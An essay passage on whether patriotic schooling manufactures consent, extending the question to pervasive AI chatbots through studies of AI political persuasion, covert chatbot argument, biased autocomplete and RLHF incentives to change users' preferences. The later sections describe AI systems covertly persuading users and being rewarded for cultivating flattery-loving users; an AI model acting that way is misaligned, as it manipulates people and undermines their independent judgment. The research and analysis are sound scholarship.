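Rosa Parks is a problem for this curriculum because students who have heard fifty stories in which the lawbreaker is wrong will need an explanation of why she was right. Dana's lesson avoids the need for one by presenting her as a tired seamstress, who hardly seems to be breaking the law on purpose when she stays in her seat.

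Hippe's main complaint is that MacMullen cites no research on why people obey. The psychologist Tom Tyler concludes that most people obey authorities they regard as legitimate, and judge legitimacy largely by whether the authorities follow fair procedures. In interviews, people who had appeared before Chicago traffic judges cared whether they had been able to give their side, whether the judge was neutral, and whether the court treated them with respect. Noticing these things doesn't require exceptional intelligence or virtue. Tyler also finds that people who misjudge their society usually think it fairer than it is, because they conform. If so, MacMullen's lessons would encourage a mistake that people already tend to make.

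MacMullen's view has some support. According to *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter expects people who have internalised legal norms to be steady citizens. The people Tyler studied had presumably heard many stories about obedience as children, so they may have complied out of habit as well as a sense of fairness. Hippe answers that general trust in the law could not have taught them to tell fair procedures from unfair ones. That is true, but they might usually obey out of habit and sometimes disobey because of their sense of fairness.

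### How much loyalty a state needs

Many people will do their part only if they expect others to do theirs. Suppose a town has 100 taxpayers, of whom 30 pay whatever happens and 70 pay only if they expect at least 60 people to pay. In ordinary times everyone expects everyone to pay, and everyone does. If a rumour spreads that people have stopped paying, the 70 stop too, and since only 30 people still pay, the 70 have no reason to start again.

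If 60 people pay whatever happens, the rumour does much less harm. Some of the other 40 may stop for a while, but they will soon see that the 60 are still paying, and start again. The best case for A3 is therefore that unconditional loyalty can protect a state in a crisis, even though it seems to do nothing in normal times.

The example also limits the argument. Raising the number of unconditional payers from 30 to 60 protects the town, but raising it further to 90 adds no protection against this danger. The 60 protect the town whether they pay because they love it, because they believe in paying debts, or because they have read the accounts and decided that the money is well spent.

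### Böckenförde's dilemma

The German constitutional judge Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde accepted something like A3 and rejected A5. In the 1960s he argued that a free, secular state depends on conditions it cannot guarantee. It can last only if its citizens restrain themselves, out of their own moral convictions and some sense of belonging together. But if the state tried to produce these convictions by legal force and official decree, it would give up the freedom that distinguishes it from the religious states it replaced. Böckenförde called this the great gamble the state had taken for the sake of freedom.

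Böckenförde was addressing German Catholics, many of whom distrusted a state without a religion, and he wanted to persuade them that it needed their help. Some readers have since concluded that the state should sponsor churches as a source of virtue. Böckenförde later said that the shared ethos came from a common culture with several sources, including Christianity, the Enlightenment and humanism.

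Böckenförde's dilemma is often cited in favour of civic education, but it is at least as good an argument against A5. Even if a free state needs loyal citizens, it doesn't follow that it may make them loyal. A defender of patriotic lessons can answer that teaching is much gentler than decree. A school that explains what the courts do, and lets pupils object, does not force anyone to believe anything. But a daily ceremony with a teacher watching is closer to what Böckenförde feared, even if the law allows a child to stay silent.

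Other German writers doubt that the dilemma is as sharp as he thought. Michael Haus argues that citizens could reach enough agreement through shared interests, mutual dependence, and lessons from a common history. Others, following Jürgen Habermas, hold that democratic debate itself generates the attitudes democracy needs. On either view, the state can help sustain itself by working properly.

### Whether the argument protects tyrants

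A dictator who jails his critics can't use A1 and A2 as they stand, because the argument is about a state that protects free judgment. He could easily use Hobbes's version, which requires only security. He could also use Galston's shorter version if we take it literally, because a secret police force provides a kind of security, and citizens who inform on their neighbours may help it do so. Galston plainly does not intend this, since he rejects "my country, right or wrong" and defends only a reasonable patriotism. But then patriotic education is justified mainly by the goodness of the state, and much less by the state's need for stability.

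A stable state may also protect the judgment of some citizens and not others. Montgomery, Alabama, was orderly in 1955, and a white resident could criticise the mayor without much fear. Black residents risked their jobs and sometimes their lives if they challenged segregation, and the state kept most of them from voting. Officials who called the bus boycott a threat to public order were right that it disturbed the existing order. Anyone who uses the stability argument must therefore show that the order it defends protects everyone's judgment. People who grew up admiring that order are badly placed to check whether it does.

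MacMullen tries to exclude bad states from his argument by assuming a long-established democracy whose rules treat everyone with roughly equal concern and give every adult an equal chance to influence them. Hippe doubts that the United States fits this description, given the role of money in its elections and its harsher treatment of street crime than of corporate crime.

MacMullen also lists five signs that it is acceptable for schools to favour an existing institution. It has lasted at least a generation, an overwhelming majority of adults support it, and those adults did not receive a biased education about it. The state permits opposition to it, and most of the people it disadvantages still think it is justified. Segregated buses would have failed these tests.

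The requirement that the adults' own education was unbiased is the most relevant to manufactured consent. Oddly, if one generation passes the test and gives its children biased lessons, those children's support will not count when they grow up, so they may not give the same lessons to their own children. MacMullen does not insist that an institution meet all five conditions, but if he drops this one, a state could cite the results of its own lessons as a reason to continue them.

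### Stability for the right reasons

Rawls does not think every lasting order is worth having. He compares an order that rests on interests to a treaty between two hostile countries. Each country keeps the treaty because breaking it would harm its interests, and will break it if the balance of power changes. He calls such an arrangement a modus vivendi, a way for opponents to live together without agreeing.

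Rawls's example is religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither side could win, and either would have stopped once it became dominant. Rawls contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies each have their own moral reasons to support the same principles of justice. We can test for such a consensus by asking whether a group would still support the principles if it became powerful enough to do without them.

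An order that citizens support in this way has what Rawls came to call stability for the right reasons. *Rawls, overlapping consensus, and stability for the right reasons* explains that each citizen develops a sense of justice and fits it into her wider beliefs.

Dana's loyalty is an awkward case. It is more than a truce, because she would probably go on supporting the constitution even if her own party or church came to dominate the country. But it rests on a warm feeling about a seamstress, and that feeling might survive just as well if the constitution changed for the worse. Her loyalty helps make the country stable, but not for the right reasons.

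Rawls also thinks that an enduring democracy, one not divided into hostile factions, needs the willing and free support of a substantial majority of its politically active citizens. If so, A5's remedy is the wrong one, because loyalty that bypasses people's judgment is not the kind of support the state needs. Rawls treats his claim as common-sense political sociology and cites no studies. It seems right about countries where people can easily hear the other side, but less obviously right about other countries.

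Rawls's most useful contribution is an alternative to A4's choice between reasoning and rhetoric. People may first accept liberal institutions reluctantly, because the alternative is civil war. The institutions then settle everyone's basic rights, which removes some of the most dangerous questions from politics. As people see others follow the rules, they begin to trust one another, and that trust grows the longer cooperation succeeds. Most people's religious and moral beliefs are loose enough to adjust. Rawls suggests that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after cooperating fairly with them for years.

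Hardly anyone in this story has worked out a theory of justice, and nobody has made them recite anything. Their loyalty also passes the test in P2, because a state that broke its promises or persecuted a minority would not earn the same trust from the people it wronged. But the process takes generations, and a new state may not have that long.

Rawls adds that for centuries people thought no society could hold together without a shared religion, and accepted intolerance as necessary for order. Nobody could know this belief was wrong until some countries practised toleration successfully. People who are sure a democracy will fall apart without patriotic schooling may be making a similar mistake.

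### Loyalty in a crisis

Brighouse objects to Galston's pantheon of heroes on practical grounds. In a free country, historians will publish the awkward facts, and educated people will find them more easily than others. Those who know the truth may come to despise the institutions that relied on the lie, or the public that believed it. In a crisis, some of them can use what they know to make it worse. Brighouse concludes that loyalty is more secure in a crisis if it rests on informed reflection.

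Some American soldiers lost heart when they noticed that German tanks had better guns, which is a small example of a false belief failing when the state most needed it.

Brighouse offers no evidence that this is typical, and there are obvious counterexamples. In wartime, people often rally to their government with little questioning, and some national myths have survived many crises. Informed reflection can also lead people to conclude that their state isn't worth saving. The warning is strongest against lessons that are false and easy to check, which describes Dana's lesson fairly well. A dictator can close the archives, so relying on loyalty based on false lessons is safer for him than for a liberal government.

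### Whether stability needs patriotism

Many things besides love of country could make citizens do their part. In 2018 the philosopher Randall Curren and the historian of education Charles Dorn defended a modest role for patriotism. They do not think patriotism is a virtue in itself. They argue that schools should aim at civic virtue, which they divide into civic intelligence, civic friendship and civic competence. They call love of country the core of what motivates civic virtue at the national level, but they don't make it a goal of teaching. They think schools should be fair and inclusive communities that help pupils understand what is good about their country, and they expect patriotic feeling to follow.

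Michael Hand, reviewing Curren and Dorn's book, replies that many people act responsibly because they care about social harmony, democracy, the rule of law or the redistribution of wealth, and he sees no reason to put love of country at the centre. Curren and Dorn acknowledge that patriotism can be combative, racially exclusive and intolerant of dissent, so Hand asks how we know that it does more good than harm. He also doubts that their proposal counts as patriotic education, since opponents of such education already favour fair schools and informed appreciation of a country's merits, and differ from Curren and Dorn only in not expecting these to make pupils patriotic.

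If Curren and Dorn are right, patriotism may help hold a country together, but schools can foster it as a by-product of treating pupils well. If Hand is right, the country may not need patriotism. Neither view gives a state much reason to require the Pledge.

James Murphy objects to a different part of A5. In *Against Civic Schooling*, he points out that writers on this subject go from the true claim that every society must educate its citizens to the conclusion that schools must do it, which doesn't follow. Many societies have formed citizens without schools. People also learn politics from families, churches, workplaces and clubs, and Murphy thinks schools are poor at instilling civic motives.

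Changes over time partly support Murphy. By the early 2000s Americans had much more schooling than their grandparents but knew no more about politics, and nearly every measure of their civic engagement had fallen for half a century. Engagement might have fallen further without the schools. But the United States survived the decline, which suggests that a state can last with citizens far less active than civics teachers would like.

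Murphy also thinks that lessons meant to unite a country can divide it. After the attacks of September 2001, American liberals and conservatives agreed that schools should teach civic virtue. Liberal teachers' groups published lessons on tolerance and on resisting a backlash, while conservatives published lessons on heroism and love of American ideals, and each side attacked the other's lessons. In the nineteenth century, American public schools had taught a general Protestantism that its supporters thought everyone could share, but Catholics and Jews disagreed. A school that tells some families that their idea of the country is wrong may weaken the loyalty the state is trying to build.

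Comparisons between countries also suggest that loyalty has other sources. Hippe describes research on social trust by the political scientists Bo Rothstein and Eric Uslaner. Researchers measure this trust by asking people whether most people can be trusted. About 60 per cent say yes in Scandinavia and about 10 per cent in Brazil. Places with more trust tend to have less crime and corruption and democratic institutions that work better. Rothstein and Uslaner trace trust to impartial government and economic equality, and they find that trust and equality are linked across countries, across American states and over time.

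Hippe also cites a study by Christian Welzel and Russell Dalton that compares allegiant citizens, who obey the law and have confidence in institutions, with assertive ones, who are critical and demand reform. Countries with more assertive citizens had more effective governments, even among democracies, while allegiance made no difference.

These findings count against A3, but they don't refute it. Good government may produce assertive citizens rather than the other way round, and a government can be effective for decades without facing a crisis in which unconditional loyalty would matter. The research also did not measure patriotic schooling. Still, the findings put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a democracy needs patriotic lessons to survive.

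The reply also requires the lessons to affect pupils strongly enough to help save a state, which they will not do if, as Murphy believes, they hardly affect pupils. But lessons with the effect the reply requires will also produce a good deal of consent, which makes the objection to that consent more serious.

### The least that would prevent collapse

The reply is much stronger for a country at real risk of collapse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state just out of civil war has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that patriotic lessons would halve it. Its chance of surviving thirty years would rise from 55 to 74 per cent. If the same lessons halved a settled democracy's yearly risk from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent, its chance of surviving thirty years would rise from 99.4 to 99.7 per cent. The lessons would reduce free consent equally in both countries, but would make the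 settled one only slightly more likely to survive.

This reply doesn't fit well with MacMullen's defence. He thinks citizens of long-established democracies have good reason to trust their institutions, but those are the states least likely to collapse. A new state may need loyalty badly but has not yet done much to deserve it.

Even in the fragile country, the reply supports only lessons that would reduce the danger, and only if nothing less manipulative would do so. Schools could first teach children from both sides to settle disputes peacefully and to accept losing an election, which requires no praise of the state. Honest courts and fair policing might help more than any lesson. If these measures were not enough, the government might be justified in introducing a shared anthem or leaving the worst massacres out of lessons for six-year-olds, but not in telling sixteen-year-olds that the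 massacres never happened.

Rejecting P4 may excuse such lessons, but the consent they produced would still not make the state legitimate. The government could instead claim that it had kept the country together long enough for people to judge it later, but that claim would be honest only if it taught the same pupils the full history when they were old enough, which Dana's school never did.

Someone also has to decide when the danger is over. The ministry that benefits from the lessons is a poor choice, since it can always find another threat. Voters would be better, but after thirty years many of them will have had the lessons themselves. It is therefore safest to set an end date at the start, while many adults still remember the war and never had the lessons.

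## How an AI system that most people use differs from a school

Most people leave school by eighteen, but they can use a pervasive AI system at any age. A pervasive system is one that a large share of a population consults daily for information, advice and writing. At twenty-seven, Dana might ask such a system how the electoral college works, have it draft a letter to her senator on the subject, and then ask it whether the letter is fair, and she could keep using it this way for fifty years.

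Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help form people's preferences as well as serve them, and that no design of the exchange is neutral. Much the same is true of a school timetable, but the replies to the manufactured-consent objection depend on particular features of the shaper (the agent or institution that forms people's attitudes). An AI system differs from a school on every feature in the table.

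| Feature | American public school | Pervasive AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Years of exposure | About thirteen, all early in life | Possibly a lifetime |
| Form of the exchange | One lesson for the whole class | A private reply to each person |
| Visibility to outsiders | Parents and journalists can read the textbook | Normally only the user and the provider can see the conversation |
| Independent providers | Thousands of school districts, but far fewer textbook publishers | A handful of large companies |
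| Control | State and local government | Companies, within limits that governments set |
| Checking | Pupils who doubt a teacher usually ask someone else | Users can easily ask the same system again |

### A private lesson

Everyone in Dana's class heard the same story about Rosa Parks, so one sceptical parent with a copy of the textbook could have complained on behalf of them all. If an AI system gives a million people slightly different answers about Parks, no single answer is a reliable guide to the rest. Researchers can send the system thousands of questions and look for a pattern, but they can't be sure it would have answered Dana the same way, especially if it remembers her earlier conversations.

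Conversation also seems to persuade people more than a fixed text does. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared the two on British political issues. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41 per cent further than reading a message from it, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent. A conversation usually also contains more information, so tailoring may not be the reason.

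People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that tried to change their minds. Some believed they were talking to another person and others to a chatbot. Those who believed it was a chatbot argued back less and were more likely to be persuaded. Many people thought an AI system's position was fixed, or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all, so they saw little point in arguing, whereas a pupil can hope to change a teacher's mind.

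When Dana asks whether her letter is fair, she is asking the system that drafted it, so the assessment may well share any slant in the draft. But if she asked the same system what was missing from the story of the tired seamstress, it would probably tell her about the Highlander School within seconds. If asked, it could also argue against the constitution as a communist or an anarchist would, which her teachers never did. The system may therefore be the easiest way Dana has ever had to check what her school taught her, even if the system itself is hard to check.

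### Companies, governments and training data

American public schools answer to elected officials, while AI companies answer mainly to their owners and customers and do not claim a right to rule anyone. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could tilt public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

Models from different companies also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

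Governments already set some rules for AI systems. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and that December the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. The order lets developers build in ideological judgments if users can readily find out about them. It does not govern what companies sell to the public, though a company that wants federal contracts may find it simpler to build one model for everybody.

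A state can influence a language model without regulating it. Models learn from enormous collections of text, and a government that controls its country's newspapers controls some of that text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated this influence in the six studies of *State media control influences large language models*, one of which compared models' output across many countries. In two others, they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive about China's institutions and leaders.

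A difference between languages could have other causes, but Waight and colleagues also traced the influence through the training data. If they are right, a chatbot may give a Chinese speaker in Vancouver a more favourable account of the Chinese government than it gives her English-speaking neighbour. This can happen even if Beijing does not regulate the company that made the chatbot and nobody at the company intended it. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* calls this influence a more insidious form of control than owning or regulating a model.

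The finding also makes it harder to count independent providers. Rival companies train their models on much of the same text, so several models might praise a constitution because they all learned from the same source. The experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers told each model what to argue. It also doesn't show whether rival models agree about politics when nobody has given them a side, or whether they agree because the evidence is good.

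### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding test of AI persuasion so far, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

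Fifty-six of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI systems did. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence over the control group, and an AI system raised them by 21 pence.

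Much of the AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from quantity. The AI systems replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. People may have been weighing the evidence, but they may also have taken a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case.

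Among the 2,782 participants who rated the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable. By comparison, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

It may also be easier for an AI system to weaken people's convictions than to deepen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations about issues such as housing and immigration, in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views. It could make them less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. This gives little support to the idea that a government could use chatbots to deepen its citizens' loyalty, though views on housing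 may not change in the same way as love of country.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these studies put people in conversations intended to change their minds, whereas ordinary users are more likely to want help with a recipe or a spreadsheet. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied the effect of covert political persuasion by a chatbot on people who were using it as they ordinarily would.

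Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

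Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. This seems right about debates, but the small effect of covert argument is harder to interpret. Covert argument could work badly, or the subject could have seldom come up. A subject that came up every day might give a different result.

The chatbot also argued against what each person already believed, whereas a system that praised a country's institutions would tell most citizens something they were already inclined to think. Nazi indoctrination in Germany was most effective where it matched local prejudice.

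Even a shift of one percentage point can matter. If 200 million adults used the same system, a one-point shift would be 2 million people. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point, and that can still decide a close race.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In this experiment, the open method had about ten times the effect of the covert one, measured in standard deviations. A company that wanted to change minds might therefore do better to argue openly, provided it could get people to listen.

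There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, observes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, but finds no evidence that it is working outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that present systems are as persuasive in the world as in the laboratory, but thinks their persuasive ability is much harder to measure than their ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. A slow drift in everyone's attitudes would be even harder to detect, because it would have no obvious starting date and no unaffected group for comparison.

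### Writing with a biased assistant

Covert influence had a larger effect when it reached people through their own writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. As some of them typed, a program suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab.

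After writing with the program's suggestions, people held opinions nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written without help. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less. About 30 per cent of those who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others, and people's opinions moved in the same direction as the suggestions. Most participants found the program reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

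These experiments come closest to showing conditioning of any on AI and politics. Their results are compatible with the small effect that Velez and colleagues found, because everyone in the writing experiments had to write an essay on the subject of the bias. The researchers built in the bias deliberately and measured opinions only over the short term.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. Writers who see suggestions at the cursor stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and extend the ones on the screen. Dana might start writing a complaint that Wyoming has as many senators as California and end up polishing a paragraph about the wisdom of the founders. She would have read and approved every word without having chosen the subject.

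The effects may also reach her readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how an assistant changes what readers think of a writer and her views. Her senator might misunderstand her views, and so might her neighbours if she posts the letter online. People judge what the country believes partly by reading what others write. School essays have no comparable effect, since hardly anyone but the teacher reads them.

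Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a single biased model could sway a whole population if enough people used it. Biased textbooks can also sway people, but only those at school while the books are in use.

### False claims and warnings

The influence of AI systems would be much less worrying if they could persuade people only of what is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to either support or debunk it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and debunking was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI.

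When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Later corrections could also undo the damage. Much therefore depends on choices the company makes before anyone uses the system. But a rule about accuracy would not prevent every misleading lesson, because Dana's lesson about the tired seamstress misled her mostly by leaving things out.

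Warnings seem to help people resist persuasion in open conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before a model tried to change their minds. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a more detailed disclosure on 60 British policy issues, using a card shown before the chat that revealed the chatbot's persuasive intent and quoted its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label had only a small effect. People may resist even without a card if they already distrust the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuades people less when they think it is biased against their party.

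But in the second writing experiment, warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. Perhaps a warned person can resist persuasion in an argument because she knows the argument is happening, while someone writing a letter is thinking about the letter. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared alongside each suggestion. They might, though people tend to stop noticing anything that appears all day.

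### Decades of use

Using an AI system for fifty years could have a large effect or almost none, depending on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose covert argument adds 1 point every eight weeks, as it did in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. If half of the accumulated effect faded in each eight-week period, the total would never rise above 2 points. If only a tenth faded, the total would level off at 10 points.

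The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a rough idea of which is more likely. A fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in about ten months is a loss of about 30 per cent every eight weeks, and at that rate the total would level off a little above 3 points. But they measured the remaining effect of a single conversation, without later reinforcement. An opinion that Dana's assistant reinforces every week, and that she repeats in her own letters, might fade more slowly. She might also get used to the arguments, and then each one would add less.

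The experiments are even less informative about children. They tested adults, most of whom already had opinions to defend, and measured their views on issues such as fracking or an economic policy. A six-year-old who asks a talking tablet who Rosa Parks was has no opinion of Parks, and she is more likely to pick up a general attitude than an opinion on a particular issue. The effect of a Nazi childhood was still visible half a century later, so how quickly adults forget a 14-minute chat may be a poor guide to what a child will retain.

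Long-term studies of children would be difficult in practice. The study of China's new politics textbook depended on provinces adopting the book in different years, but a company can release a new model to all its users in the same week.

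## Testing each reply against an AI system that shapes attitudes

A company that runs a pervasive AI system claims no right to rule anyone, so the manufactured-consent objection does not apply to it directly. But the same problem can arise in two ways. A government might get companies to build models whose output favors the country, then cite the resulting support. Or a company might influence its users' values for years, then cite their approval to justify giving its models those values.

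Brighouse, Levine and the others developed their arguments with schools in mind, so the conclusions drawn here about AI are not theirs. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have studied how such systems change what people want, but they write about preferences in general rather than consent to a state.

### Defaults that somebody chose

The reply that every state shapes its citizens' attitudes relies on the fact that no state can avoid doing so. Something similar is true of AI. If Dana asks whether the electoral college is fair, a model can say yes, say no, list arguments on both sides or decline to answer, and any of these may affect what she thinks.

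OpenAI does not claim that its models are free of values. It publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants them to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that deciding what counts as helpful and safe involves value judgments that intelligence alone cannot settle. It distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which apply unless someone asks for something else.

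A company chooses these defaults and can change them. OpenAI's first Model Spec included the line "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). The October 2026 revision removed much of the guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it also played down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, and objects that loving humanity is hardly a matter of style. A school district may need years to replace a textbook, but a company can give all its users a model with new defaults in a week. P4 applies only to what a shaper can avoid, so a company must do more than a school to satisfy it.

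A company can also measure how its model's defaults affect users' opinions by giving two randomly chosen groups different versions and comparing their opinions a year later. An education ministry could not easily do this with syllabuses. The company is therefore in much the same position as Carolyn, the cafeteria manager who could predict the effect of every layout, and like her it is responsible for the side effects it foresees.

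The reply works best for values that a model picks up from its training text. If most English-language books treat the US Constitution with respect, a model will probably learn to do the same, although nobody at the company asked for it. This resembles the weak conditioning that Brighouse attributes to courts and public holidays. But once the company has measured the slant, leaving it in place is also a choice. The company therefore has to justify each default it understands and could change, though it doesn't have to justify building a model that has some values.

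### A user whose preferences change

The no-baseline argument, that there is no unshaped Dana to compare with the real one, has a counterpart in research on AI. Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the model for answers like those they rated highly. Micah Carroll and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that existing alignment approaches assume people's preferences are fixed. If a system can change what people want, these approaches may reward it for doing so, even in ways people would not choose.

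Carroll and colleagues model the problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent takes a series of actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed rule determines the agent's reward. In the dynamic version, the rule represents what a person wants, and the agent's actions can change it. The agent can then earn more reward either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something that is easier to provide.

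Suppose Dana wants balanced answers about the constitution from an AI system. Her preferences would not change if she got them for a year, but she would come to like flattery if the system gave her flattering answers instead.

| What Dana receives for a year | Rating out of 10 by her original preferences | Rating out of 10 by her preferences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced answers | 8 | 8 |
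| Flattering answers | 4 | 9 |

A system will flatter her if it aims at her later rating, but not if it aims at her original one. In Kanwal and Tran's summary, Carroll and colleagues show that common training methods already favour people's preferences from particular times: methods that imitate past behaviour favour early preferences, RLHF favours later ones, and recommender systems favour whatever engages people at the moment.

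Judging the system by Dana's original preferences can penalize it for teaching her something. Suppose it told her about the Highlander School, and she came to prefer full histories to simple ones. By her original preferences, the system would have done badly. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of handling changing preferences and find that each either tends to allow unwanted influence or is too cautious.

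One cautious rule lets a system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. But if Dana might turn into someone who hates talking about politics, that version of her would prefer silence, so the rule would require the system to stay silent. Kanwal and Tran expect this rule to recommend doing nothing in many real situations.

They would instead limit how far and how fast a system may move people. At each moment, they compare the preferences a person is likely to have with those she would have had under some baseline. The gap must never exceed a set maximum, and the total of the gaps over time must stay within a second limit. The baseline may itself involve shaping by others, as with a pupil who has a human tutor.

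A company could make this limit almost meaningless by choosing a convenient baseline. Suppose its models raise average support for the constitution by one point a year for twenty years. If the company compares each year's model with one that never favoured the constitution, the gap grows to 20 points, and the yearly gaps add up to 210. If it compares each year's model only with the previous year's, the gap is one point every year, and the yearly gaps add up to 20.

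Nobody can say what Dana would want if nothing had influenced her, so the no-baseline argument is correct on that point. But a company can still compare her with people who use a different model, at least until everyone has used similar systems for decades.

### Rivals that agree

Levine's reply depends on children hearing from many people besides their teachers. Dana will still hear from a minister, an uncle and a television presenter. But the minister may draft sermons with the same AI system Dana uses, the presenter may research the news with it, and the uncle may use it to settle arguments. She could hear its view of the constitution from all three, even on a day when she doesn't use it herself.

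Companies have their own version of Levine's reply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with the company in November 2026, says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentrated power. That is plausible for market power, but a choice of models helps with consent only if the models would give different answers when the evidence called for them.

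In the earlier example, praise from one independent source raised Dana's confidence in the constitution from 50 to 73 per cent. If that source is an AI model, praise from a second, independent model should raise it to 88. But if there is an even chance that the second model repeats the first, perhaps because both learned from the same text, its praise should raise her confidence only to 79.

Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made that work collectively less diverse. AI might also make political opinions less diverse, though the study was not about politics.

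In one respect, Levine's reply is stronger for AI than for schools. Few children can change schools because they dislike a history lesson, but Dana can put the same question to three companies' models in a couple of minutes. She can also ask one model to argue for different sides. But she has little reason to do either unless she already doubts the first answer. And if most people ask for arguments on their own side, opinions across the country may vary even though each person hears little disagreement.

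Researchers could test how much of the reply still holds by describing several constitutions, including some bad ones, to rival models without naming the countries. If the models condemn the bad ones and disagree about the difficult ones, they would protect Dana's judgment at least as well as her minister and her uncle do. If they praise every constitution, having more companies would not protect her judgment.

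### A duty to support a company?

People who base the legitimacy of states on justice rely on the fact that people who live side by side need one authority to settle their disputes. Waldron gave this answer to Simmons's example of the Institute that bills a philosopher who never joined it. An AI company is much more like the Institute than like a state. Two farmers who claim the same field need a single court, but they can consult different chatbots. However just and useful the company is, Dana has no obvious duty to support it or to let it influence her.

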